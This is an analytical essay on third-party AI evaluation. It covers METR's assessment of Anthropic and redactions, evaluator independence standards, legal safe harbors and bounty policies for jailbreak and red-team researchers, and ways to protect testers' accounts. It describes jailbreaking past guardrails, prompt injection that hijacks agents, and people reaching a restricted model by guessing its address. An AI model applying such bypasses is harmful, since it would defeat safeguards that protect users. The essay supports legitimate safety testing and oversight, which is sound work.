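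If AI-assisted research is dangerously fast, a detailed account of how Anthropic does it could make the problem worse, which is a real safety reason to withhold the details. But Anthropic would also want to keep them from its competitors for ordinary business reasons, and readers can't tell which reason mattered more for a given passage.

METR's terms let it disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information. Its assessment opens with a notice about both. A table then lists important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss, although METR warns that some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic removed. METR had used a simpler method in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, where it tried to mark where non-public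 evidence had informed its conclusions.

These notices show readers where the gaps are, but readers still can't check whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly. This is a serious limitation because METR said much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team didn't fully agree. Brinsa quotes METR as writing that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

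In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She reasoned that companies can copy each other's safety practices only if they know the details, and that scientists outside the industry need the same details to help set standards. Publishing evidence also helps the public tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra thought METR's August report on a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face had come fairly close to this ideal. She wrote that a careful reader's interpretation of that report would be "about as good as mine", which clearly isn't true of the November assessment.

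### Minimum terms for an agreement

METR could describe the redactions because its terms allowed it to. A less established evaluator might not know to ask for such terms, or might lack the bargaining power to get them. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, has therefore written a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. METR and SecureBio are among its early adopters.

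AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* quotes it. This wording suits different kinds of study, since a self-harm test may need only prompts and answers, while a study of the model's internal workings needs much more. But a company and an evaluator may disagree about what is sufficient.

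AEF-1 also forbids the company under evaluation from exercising "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", according to Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). Evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest and complete a checklist. One item covers whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

In September 2026, less than a week after Amodei's proposal, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter signed by more than 100 people. The letter calls for evaluators to have full editorial control over their work, access equivalent to that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and unfiltered communication with the company's board. The signatories also want each company to use several evaluation organizations and let them say publicly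 where they disagree.

The signatories also want companies to limit non-disclosure agreements and allow the release of evidence as well as findings. Under their proposal, companies could redact material only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic had a broader right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, although it could argue that the redactions it made protected intellectual property or public safety.

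The letter calls for a "time-limited redaction process". This seems to mean the company must finish its review by a deadline, so it couldn't delay a report indefinitely, but the redacted evidence might still stay secret. An expiry date on the redactions themselves would help more in METR's case, since a research method that would help a competitor in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later.

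Finally, the signatories want evaluators protected from retaliation for unflattering conclusions. They mention lawsuits, and they want funding that would continue despite a dispute with the company. Protecting an evaluator from losing its next invitation would be harder, because the company could give another reason for choosing someone else. A contract covering several future models would reduce this problem until the contract came up for renewal.

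### Disputes over independence

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the Forum's members are independent enough. His post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support the evaluation groups. Staff move between the companies, charities and evaluation groups. After he published the post in November, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1, and on December 3 he published a second post about the gaps he saw in the standard.

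The checklist question about employment covers only people who work for the company at the time of the evaluation. It leaves out recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, whereas the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". METR evidently didn't hide this, since Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures, but someone who read only the checklist answer would have missed an obvious conflict. The Forum could fix this by adding a question about past and prospective jobs.

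Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but wouldn't prevent it from working as an assessor for OpenAI. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, there is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

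His objection about future access is harder to answer. He imagines an evaluator who writes a glowing report because he worries that anything less would lose him a job offer and his next invitation. Disclosing the conflict over future invitations does little to resolve it, because every invited evaluator who hopes to return has the same one. An evaluator may also have more to lose than one assignment. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it uses the access and tokens they provide in both its research and its evaluations.

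METR's record offers some evidence that an invited evaluator can criticize a company and keep its access. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, which had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that appeared later, but called the report's own evidence inadequate. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access a few months later. However, dropping such a well-known evaluator would have attracted attention, and a small university team wouldn't have that protection.

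The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees.

Anthropic has compared its arrangement to resident bank examiners, but Anthropic can send its evaluators home and a bank can't, so Gyges is right that the evaluators lack authority. METR's work is still useful, since it exposed the difference between Anthropic's public and private reports without any power to compel the company. Anthropic has set a target of December 15, 2026, for a proposal on how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

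### Why uninvited tests are still necessary

METR's assessment occupied about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and covered one subject at one company. At that rate, a few invited organizations can't examine every way a popular chatbot might harm someone. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes outside evaluators as valuable partly because their varied expertise reflects the many ways people use these systems. A company may not know which experts it is missing. It also has little reason to invite someone like Reid Southen, whose tests suggested that Midjourney was copying films.

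Independent tests are also easier for other people to check. If the university team publishes its prompts, another team with an account can send them to the same chatbot and compare the answers, although filters and updates may change the results. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's analysis without the internal data. Independent researchers can also keep testing after release, when the company may have changed the model or its filters since the invited evaluators saw it.

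The Forum's letter describes embedded evaluation as a complement to wider access for independent researchers, not a replacement for it. If the university team asks for an evaluation agreement and the developer never replies, the team can test only under the standard terms, with whatever protection the developer offers to people it didn't invite.

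## Company promises not to sue, and the reporting rules attached

A developer can protect testers it didn't invite by publishing a promise not to sue them. Software companies have done this for years, often as part of a *bug bounty*, a program that pays outsiders to report flaws. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, promises not to take civil or criminal action over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty rules. In exchange, researchers accept limits on what they test and when they publish.

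### From software to social media to AI

In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook to add a similar exception to its terms for public-interest projects that collected data by script or used test accounts. Facebook considered this for months and then refused, saying it couldn't tell good-faith uses of these tools from bad ones.

In January 2022 the Institute proposed a law instead. Its draft bill would remove civil and criminal liability for collecting certain information from social media platforms. To qualify, a project would have to aim to inform the public, protect users' privacy and avoid materially burdening the platform. Anyone who met these conditions could rely on the law, even without a university post or press card, and a court would decide whether they had met them. Three senators included the text, almost word for word, in a draft of the Platform Accountability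 and Transparency Act.

That draft wouldn't have helped chatbot testers, because it defined a platform as a service for public interactions between users. Longpre and colleagues adapted the idea for AI in 2024 and turned it back into a voluntary promise. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers can make such commitments before any legislation passes. But a company can give up only its own claims, while a law can also restrict prosecutors and other people who might sue.

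### What each clause gives up

The text Longpre and colleagues proposed begins with a promise not to "threaten or bring any legal action" against good-faith researchers who follow the company's disclosure policy. It is sensible for the promise to cover threats, since a lawyer's letter can stop a study without a lawsuit. Four more specific commitments follow.

The company promises not to sue under Section 1201 for circumventing the technical measures that protect the services its policy covers. This removes the risk of owing the company damages for each act of circumvention. The promise adds little protection for jailbreaking, because the Register of Copyrights has already found that prompting a model past its guardrails isn't circumvention. It would help someone who breaks the encryption on a model inside a phone app, if the policy covers the app. Anyone else who owns copyrighted material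 protected by the same measures could still sue.

The company declares the research "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and similar state laws. This rules out a lawsuit by the company and also makes prosecution difficult, because the crime requires unauthorized access and the computer's owner has authorized the access in writing. But the company can authorize access only to its own computers. If a tester tricks an AI agent into opening another firm's database, that firm hasn't authorized the access.

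The proposed wording authorizes only "your security research", although the proposal as a whole covers any behavior that the usage policy disallows. A company adopting the text should replace "security" with a broader term.

The company waives any terms that would prohibit the research, "but only for the limited purpose of your model research under this policy". This is the most useful commitment for someone with a valid account, since breach of contract is the claim a company is most likely to have. The waiver should cover the scripts and jailbreaks in the self-harm study, but it's less clear that it would let the team publish the grader it trained on the chatbot's answers. Because the waiver applies to "restrictions", a clause requiring the researcher to cover the company's losses might still apply. The separate terms of a cloud host or reseller certainly would still apply.

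**Other people's lawsuits.** If someone else sues the researcher, the company promises to "take steps to make known that you conducted good faith research". This promise is the weakest of the four because it amounts to a letter of support. If a chatbot reveals a private person's medical history and the researcher publishes it by mistake, that person can still sue, and the company hasn't promised to pay for the researcher's lawyer.

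GitHub tries to prevent third parties from suing researchers who report flaws. It shares details from a report with an affected third party only after that party promises not to take legal action, and it reveals the researcher's identity only with the researcher's written permission. An AI developer could do the same when it reports a flaw to companies that have built products on its model.

These commitments don't prevent criminal prosecution, for example over illegal images that a test produces. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommend that governments issue clear guidelines and, where appropriate, their own safe harbors for this kind of testing.

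The proposed promise may also fail to cover honest mistakes. It protects researchers "as long as" they comply with the policy, so one slip in ten thousand prompts could put the protection in doubt. A template from disclose.io, a project that publishes standard terms for security research, expressly covers "accidental, good-faith violations", and AI developers should copy that phrase.

### Who decides what counts as good faith

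Longpre and colleagues consider the most important condition to be that the company does not have sole discretion to decide who acted in good faith. In early 2024, both Meta and Anthropic reserved that discretion. Anthropic still does, writing in its May 2026 bug bounty policy that "we reserve final and sole discretion for whether you are acting in good faith". Its promise not to sue applies to people who qualify "in our sole determination".

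A promise on these terms gives a researcher little to rely on. The company would most want to sue after an embarrassing paper, which is also when it would be most tempted to see bad faith. Anthropic softens the clause by saying that it will "generally presume" good faith if the researcher follows its rules. American courts also often require a company to use its discretion under a contract honestly. But a researcher might have to go through a lawsuit, which the promise was meant to prevent, to benefit from that rule.

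The Knight proposal and HackerOne offer better ways to resolve disputes. The Knight proposal would have a court decide. HackerOne says the company and the researcher should try to agree, and should look to best practices and standards if they can't. It also says a company may not withdraw protection retroactively. Relying on best practices works fairly well for software, where researchers broadly agree on what is acceptable. AI researchers have fewer shared norms, so best practices may not resolve many disputes.

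An invited evaluator can avoid some of this doubt. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that the evaluation agreement include a safe harbor specifying which activities are protected and when protection ends.

### What seven developers offered in 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers in early 2024. None offered a full legal safe harbor for research on harmful outputs.

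| Developer | Legal protection for testers, early 2024 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, plus "academic model safety research" from late January | Unclear which activities counted |
| Anthropic | Security research | Anthropic alone judged good faith |
| Meta | Security and privacy flaws, including extraction of Llama 2's training data | Meta alone judged good faith |
| Cohere | No safe harbor, but its usage policy allowed adversarial attacks | Testers had to report violative outputs immediately and use them only to document the attack |
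| Google | None | |
| Inflection | None | |
| Midjourney | None | |

Longpre and colleagues considered OpenAI's version the closest to a full safe harbor. Cohere's short note had one advantage over the security-only promises. It permitted the attack itself, so a red-teamer who followed its conditions wouldn't have broken the usage policy.

A year later Stanford HAI still found no major developer with comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

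### What OpenAI and Anthropic cover now

Both companies now invite more reports about AI than they did in 2024, but they still treat jailbreaks separately from security flaws.

OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on March 25, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks in which someone else's text takes over a user's AI agent and makes it leak data or do harm, if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers leaks of proprietary information about the model's reasoning and ways around account controls. Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

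The self-harm study would meet the first of those conditions but might fail the second. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 4 percent of long conversations, there may be no single fix. The company may have to retrain the model and then check whether the problem is gone.

In the launch announcement, OpenAI asks for reports about "evading account restrictions/suspensions/bans" but makes no legal promise. Evading a ban is among the riskier things a tester can do under the CFAA. A researcher could argue that OpenAI's invitation was permission, but written authorization would be safer. OpenAI's general page on reporting flaws refers readers to the bounty program for detailed rules. Before starting, a tester should check that those rules still contain the 2024 language on model safety research. OpenAI's separate policy on assigning public identifiers to security flaws excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations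 and policy bypasses.

In practice, Anthropic's promise not to sue covers only security research. Its May 2026 bounty policy concerns "vulnerabilities in our infrastructure and code" and puts jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations out of scope. Anthropic asks people to email it about those problems, but the legal promise covers only research done "in accordance with this Policy", so a red-teamer who reports a jailbreak by email has no clear protection. The policy also lacks three of the commitments that Longpre and colleagues proposed: declaring research authorized under the CFAA, waiving conflicting terms and offering help if someone else sues.

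The disclosure program that Anthropic (2026) closed on the same day was just as narrow and expressly excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". The newer wording is friendlier, but a jailbreaker is in much the same legal position under it.

Both companies have paid for jailbreaks on subjects they chose. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of its biology and chemistry questions. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for jailbreaks that consistently defeated an unreleased set of filters. Neither program would have helped a team studying self-harm advice. OpenAI required an application, so its program was closer to invited evaluation than to independent testing.

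Some companies make a stronger promise, but only for security research. IBM (2025) treats good-faith security research as authorized, waives conflicting terms, and says it will make the authorization known if a third party sues. A company could extend the same promise to research on harmful output.

Companies may hesitate to promise not to sue because almost anyone can make a chatbot say something objectionable, whereas they can fix a software bug and close the report. OpenAI gives the example of a jailbreak that produces rude language. Paying for every such report would be expensive and not very useful, which is a reason to limit the rewards. Promising not to sue the people who send in minor reports costs a company much less.

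The same pattern appears across the industry. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* reports that 90 percent of vendors' policies put model extraction in scope, compared with 71 percent for prompt injection, 45 percent for harmful output and 27 percent for jailbreaks. These shares must apply only to policies that state whether a flaw is in scope, since most vendors didn't mention AI flaws at all. The study also found that most publicly reported AI incidents concern the safety of a system's output, which these policies often leave out.

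### HackerOne's framework and its missing adopters

HackerOne's AI safe harbor fills much of this gap in principle, because it covers harmful output as well as security flaws. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, relax its terms for that research, take no legal action against the researchers, and support them if third parties bring claims.

Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, whereas its older safe harbor for security research is on by default in new programs. Adopting the AI version doesn't change which systems a program covers. A company could display the AI badge while leaving its main chatbot out of scope, so testers also need to check the scope.

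No major AI developer appears to have announced adopting the framework. HackerOne's launch announcement named Anthropic as a customer but didn't name any adopters. The AI safe harbor field is blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond when CyberScoop asked for comment on the launch.

### What researchers promise in return

Under the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, researchers would test only the systems in scope, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period. They would also avoid disrupting the service or harming its users. If a test exposed someone's private data, they would have to stop, report the exposure immediately and delete all copies of the data.

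Most of these duties suit AI testing well enough, but many security policies add a rule that does not. Anthropic tells researchers to avoid exploiting a flaw "beyond what is minimally required" to prove that it exists, and IBM has a similar rule. This is sensible for a software bug, because one successful break-in proves the flaw exists and a second only adds risk. In the self-harm study, one dangerous answer is enough to prove that the chatbot can fail, but not to measure how often it does. If an AI developer copied the rule into a safe harbor for harmful output, the team might have to stop after its first bad transcript. A better rule would let researchers collect enough answers to estimate a failure rate and require them to store the dangerous ones securely.

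Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, ask for such rates. Their 2025 post announced *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper with 34 authors that proposed a system for reporting AI flaws. It has three main parts:

- A standard *flaw report* identifies the system, the time of the test, the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policies it violates. For harmful outputs, it should also include how often they occur.
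- *Flaw bounties* would reward reports about safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Researchers could report anonymously and still exchange messages with the company.
- A *Disclosure Coordination Center* would receive reports and send them to every company affected.

The center addresses the difficulty of reporting flaws that several models share. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, and someone who finds one that works on five chatbots may currently have to send five reports under five sets of rules. According to Longpre and Appel, many researchers tell only one developer, and some tell nobody.

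A shared center would also create a risk, since each additional recipient of a working jailbreak could leak it. The center wouldn't extend anyone's legal protection either. If the researcher tried the jailbreak on five developers' chatbots and only one developer had promised not to sue, the other four still could.

Reporting a flaw anonymously protects a researcher less with an AI model than with ordinary software, because the developer can search its logs for the prompts in the report and find the account that sent them.

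Longpre and Appel's version of the safe harbor is slightly more generous than the 2024 text because the company would not take legal action if there was "no evidence" that the researcher had broken the rules. This favors the researcher in doubtful cases, although a company with complete logs could probably find evidence of some small violation.

### How long researchers have to wait

A waiting period gives the company time to fix a flaw before attackers learn about it. Policies differ on how long the wait lasts and who can extend it.

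| Policy | When the researcher may publish |
|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues' proposal, 2024 | After an agreed period, usually 90 days from the report |
| OpenAI's bounty rules, April 2023 | When OpenAI authorizes it, with a target of 90 days |
| IBM, February 2025 | After a "reasonable" time that IBM defines, preferably at least 30 days after the fix |
| Anthropic's bounty, May 2026 | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
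| Transluce, security flaws, August 2026 | Generally within 60 days of notifying the developer |
| Transluce, behavioral flaws, August 2026 | Case by case, possibly with no notice |

According to SiliconANGLE (2023), the OpenAI rules set a target for the company but no date after which a researcher could publish without its approval. Anthropic says that it fully supports public disclosure and asks only to coordinate the timing, but its policy sets no deadline for the confirmation. Without a fixed period after which researchers may publish, these rules could keep them quiet indefinitely if a company never fixes the flaw or never answers.

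Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has its own *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. The policy defines a security vulnerability as a problem that is widely agreed to be undesirable, that malicious people could soon exploit, and that has a feasible technical fix. This includes the most serious jailbreaks, such as those that unlock help with biological weapons. Transluce generally tells the developer about such vulnerabilities first and won't delay publication for more than 60 days unless both sides agree to wait and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem.

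Transluce classifies most other problems with a model's behavior as *behavioral flaws*, such as flattery, manipulation, hate speech and harm to users' mental health. It decides case by case whether to warn the developer, considering whether a fix exists, whether the company is likely to apply it in time, and whether secrecy would help or hurt the public.

The self-harm study shows why the distinction makes sense. If the team waits 90 days to publish, parents won't know during that time which chatbot is the most dangerous. Publishing the failure rates would barely help attackers, since the chatbots already give bad advice without being attacked. There is still a case for giving the company short notice, because it might be able to add a filter within a week. The team could also publish the rates at once and hold back any prompts that a distressed teenager might copy.

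Transluce may give no advance notice to developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that have a pattern of retaliating against researchers. This gives companies a reason to promise not to sue, since a company that refuses may learn of a flaw only when it becomes public. Users could also be harmed if attackers exploit the flaw before the company fixes it. Transluce can still choose to warn the company, and it can withhold details that would mainly help attackers.

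A researcher who follows Transluce's timetable could still lose the protection of a company's promise not to sue. Suppose a developer adopts the text that Longpre and colleagues proposed, with a 90-day wait, and the researcher publishes on day 61. The promise would no longer apply, because it covers only people who follow the developer's policy. When a developer offers no promise, the researcher has no such protection to lose by publishing early.

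### People who only pretend to be researchers

Facebook's 2018 objection also applies to AI, because someone who wants instructions for a weapon could ask for the same protection as a university team.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on people's conduct, judged afterwards, so calling oneself a researcher wouldn't be enough. A person who kept or used the instructions, or never reported the flaw, would have broken the conditions, and the company could sue as before. The promise also leaves the company's filters in place. On this view, a legal safe harbor gives almost nothing to someone who misuses the model, and that seems mostly right.

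The reply is weaker where the company can't see the relevant conduct. A patient misuser could find two jailbreaks, report the less useful one and keep the other, and still look like an exemplary researcher to the company. Judging conduct afterwards also cannot undo a serious harm, so a company still needs safeguards that work before the model's answer appears. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that these trade-offs need more empirical study.

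The other weakness is that honest researchers can't be sure of protection when they begin if their conduct is judged only afterwards. Under the Knight proposal, a researcher sued by a platform would have to show a court that the project met the conditions. A university might pay for that defense, but an independent artist probably couldn't. HackerOne advises researchers to ask about borderline methods before using them. That would remove much of the doubt, but it also means asking the company's permission, which independent evaluation isn't supposed to need.

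## Ways to protect researchers' accounts

A company that promises not to sue researchers can still suspend their accounts, which is the penalty testers are most likely to face. Waiving the usage policy for research helps a little, because a researcher covered by the waiver hasn't broken the rules. But the software that flags accounts reacts to prompts, and it can't identify researchers covered by the waiver unless the company builds in a way to check.

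Longpre and colleagues therefore paired their legal safe harbor with a technical one. The company would promise to make "all reasonable efforts to not penalize" accounts used for good-faith research, as long as the researchers follow its disclosure policy. It would also make four commitments:

- It won't limit research because the results may be against its interests.
- It will run a research access program with independent, transparent and timely review of proposals.
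- It will offer a transparent appeal when it restricts an account for alleged misuse.
- It will reinstate researchers if it finds that it penalized them for good-faith work.

A company's promise not to ban researchers for publishing embarrassing papers would be hard to enforce, because the company can cite the jailbreaks in a paper as its reason for a ban. Commitments to review research proposals, answer appeals and restore accounts matter more because an outsider can check whether the company kept them.

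The word "penalize" also needs a definition. In its 2025 brief, Stanford HAI extends the protection to rate limits, which can stall a study without closing the account. Other restrictions are harder to notice. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company can make that model refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, which would skew a flagged researcher's results. A useful safe harbor would require companies to switch off such measures for approved studies, or at least tell the researcher about them. Filters that apply to everyone could stay on, since the self-harm study is meant to test the chatbot as teenagers encounter it.

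### Vouching before the test

A company has to tell researchers from attackers either before the test or after a suspension. Longpre and colleagues offer a design for each.

The first way is for the developer to let trusted universities, nonprofits or government bodies decide who gets research access. For the self-harm study, the university would review the team's plan and give the team an API key. The developer could trace everything sent with that key to the university, which would be responsible if a team member used the key to plan a crime.

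Longpre and colleagues suggested starting with the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government program that already distributes credits from AI developers to researchers. NAIRR would help choose the partners, including universities abroad and nonprofits such as EleutherAI. This would stop a developer from approving only a few friendly institutions.

Meta gave researchers independent access to its social media user data with the University of Michigan as the intermediary, which shows that a large company will sometimes let a university manage access to something sensitive. A university that managed red-teamers' access to AI models would be taking on a different kind of risk, because red-teamers make a model produce new and possibly dangerous material, while the researchers using Meta's data were studying what already existed.

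It's also unclear what being "responsible" for misuse would mean. OpenAI's contract for cybersecurity customers suggests what a developer might ask for. The customer answers for everything done with its approved credentials. If use that breaks the program's terms leads other people to bring claims against OpenAI, the customer must cover those claims, without the usual limits on the customer's liability. A university facing those terms might vouch for very few red-teamers. Universities could more easily accept a rule that a careless university loses the right to vouch.

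### Registering first and appealing afterwards

The second design leaves access with the company but gives suspended researchers a fair appeal. The appendix to the paper by Longpre and colleagues sketches a version that works like this:

1. Before testing, the researchers file a form with their names, API key, institution, timeline and the forbidden topics they plan to study. They later report any flaws through the same system.
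2. If the company's software flags the account, the company looks for a matching form. If there isn't one, it can suspend the account.
3. If there is a form, the company checks three things: whether the account belongs to a recognized research institution, whether the violations fit the registered topics and dates, and whether the researchers have broken the disclosure policy.
4. If the account passes but the company is still worried, it can suspend the account and send its reasons to the institution or the project's supervisor.
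5. The researchers can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who applies published criteria within a fixed time, such as 30 days. The company can ask the head of the department whether the institution stands by the work.

If the self-harm team had registered, a burst of prompts about hiding injuries would match its registration form, but a request for bomb-making instructions would not. But good research often changes direction. If the team noticed in week three that the chatbot was also encouraging eating disorders, it would need a quick way to add that topic before investigating it.

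Losing an account for thirty days would also seriously disrupt a six-week study, and the developer might replace the model before the appeal ends. Unless the danger is urgent, it would make more sense for the company to call the researcher's supervisor before suspending the account.

Registration also gives the company advance notice of a study. A developer that learns in March about a self-harm study planned for May could add a filter in April. Users would benefit, but the study would no longer show how the product had been responding to them. To prevent this, the university could hold the full plan and give the company only a code for the account. The company would ask about the plan if its software flagged that account.

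### What registration does to the odds

Reviewing accounts only after they are flagged is difficult because so few of them belong to researchers. In a hypothetical example, 200 of 100,000 flagged accounts belong to researchers, and a reviewer correctly clears 95 percent of those and wrongly clears 2 percent of the other 99,800. The reviewer then clears 190 researchers and 1,996 other accounts, more than ten times as many.

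Now suppose the company gives research exemptions only to people who registered before testing. Of the 200 researchers, 160 registered, as did 100 impostors. The same reviewer looks only at those 260 accounts.

| Invented example | Review of all flagged accounts | Review of registered accounts only |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts to review | 100,000 | 260 |
| Researchers cleared | 190 | 152 |
| Others cleared | 1,996 | 2 |
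| Researchers' share of those cleared | 9% | 99% |
| Researchers not cleared | 10 | 48 |

The improvement comes almost entirely from the smaller pool, since the reviewer is no better at the job. But the smaller pool also leaves 48 researchers unprotected instead of 10, including 40 who never registered. The company could protect some of them by still letting them use its ordinary appeals process.

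The 99 percent figure is probably too optimistic, because an impostor who has bothered to register will have a cover story ready. If the reviewer cleared half of the impostors instead of 2 percent, researchers would make up about three quarters of the cleared accounts, which is still far better than 9 percent.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse. Some of the 1,996 people wrongly cleared as researchers would therefore be harmless users who deserved their accounts back anyway.

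### Verified access for security and biology

Developers already check the identities of professionals who want to use AI models in cybersecurity or biology, and relax safeguards for those who pass. Using models for this work is different from testing the models themselves.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. An independent researcher can apply for the lowest tier, which requires an identity check, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. AppSec Santa (2026), a security website, published a researcher's account of being blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon.

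OpenAI began its own trusted access program for cybersecurity in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026) and now offers two tiers under the name Daybreak. Its biology program is open only to vetted organizations, which must report suspected misuse within 24 hours (*Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*).

| Program, late 2026 | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
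| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Work such as analyzing malware and confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized attacks on computer systems |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users, reviewed with the US government | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organizations and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, but generally not Astra |
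| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses and other enterprises | Fewer refusals on more models, including Astra, and access to specialized hacking models |
| OpenAI, biology | Vetted organizations | Approved biology research on its main models |

Anthropic also has a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which researchers can apply for advanced biology capabilities, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes a similar program for security work, which serves a "trusted group" of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners.

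None of these programs gives members general permission to test the developer's own safeguards. Anthropic adjusts only its cybersecurity safeguards for members and applies its usage policy "in full", so even members with Red Team Access need separate authorization to jailbreak Claude. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that users own or have explicit permission to test, which excludes ChatGPT unless OpenAI agrees.

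OpenAI's biology terms are slightly more permissive. They allow activities described in an approved application and mention biosecurity, so a laboratory could ask to test the model's biology filters, though OpenAI could refuse.

OpenAI has arranged some safeguard tests separately. It gave the American and British government AI institutes access to one of its hacking models so the institutes could evaluate the model's abilities and safeguards, according to its *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem*.

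Verified-access programs also fall well short of a technical safe harbor. The company decides who gets in. Anthropic may withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, and OpenAI may suspend a cybersecurity customer without a refund. Still, these programs show that developers can verify strangers quickly and apply different rules to particular accounts. A company that wanted to protect safety testers could reuse much of the same system.

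### Stolen keys and misuse

A research key would be worth stealing. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (Qiaeru, 2026) describes a Discord group that found a restricted Anthropic model by guessing its web address, with help from a contractor's access. An honest researcher could also lend a key to a friend who turned out to be careless.

The cybersecurity programs already take precautions that would suit research keys. Anthropic requires members to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026, it will stop accepting these keys even in its lowest tier. OpenAI forbids customers from sharing approved credentials and requires them to report suspected unauthorized use immediately.

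How much a thief gains depends on what the key does. A key that makes the model refuse less is dangerous if stolen. The self-harm study needs only a key that prevents automatic suspension and leaves every filter running, which is much less useful to a thief, especially if it works only for that study's topics and dates.

A narrow exemption for researchers arguably adds only a little risk, which is worth taking to learn about the flaws they report. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) goes further and argues that safety testing adds no safety risk, because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. That claim is too strong, because a malicious user with a research exemption could keep trying jailbreaks for weeks without the bans that would otherwise slow them down.

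### Favoritism and people without institutions

Letting universities vouch for researchers reduces companies' power to favor people they know, but universities also favor some researchers over others. A well-known professor will get a university's backing more easily than a new student with an awkward idea. This matters because, according to Klyman and colleagues, laboratories with direct connections to the companies already do much of the research. Publishing how many applications each partner accepted and rejected, with reasons, would at least make any pattern of favoritism visible.

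Accounts are harder to protect when researchers have no institution. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney banned, co-wrote the safe-harbor paper, which lists no institution for him. His account would apparently fail the first check in the paper's appendix. A nonprofit could vouch for people like him. A company can also verify individuals directly, as Anthropic does for its lowest tier, but they can't remain anonymous.

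Journalists may be unwilling to register, since few would want to tell a company in advance what they were investigating. Letting them appeal a suspension on the basis of their conduct would work better for them, though it would make the reviewer's job harder.

Developers can also exclude researchers because of where they work. In an October 2026 version of its program page, Anthropic lists reasons it may refuse an organization, including the legal environment where the organization operates and the risk that someone could force the organization to hand over access. These are reasonable concerns about hacking tools, but applying them to every kind of safety research could shut out researchers who test models in languages the developer's staff don't speak.

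### Who would pay for the reviews

Reviewing all 100,000 accounts in the invented example, at ten minutes each, would take nearly 17,000 hours, or more than eight people working full time for a year. Reviewing only the 260 registered accounts would take one person about a week. Someone would also have to process the registrations, but that work grows with the number of applicants rather than the number of flagged accounts.

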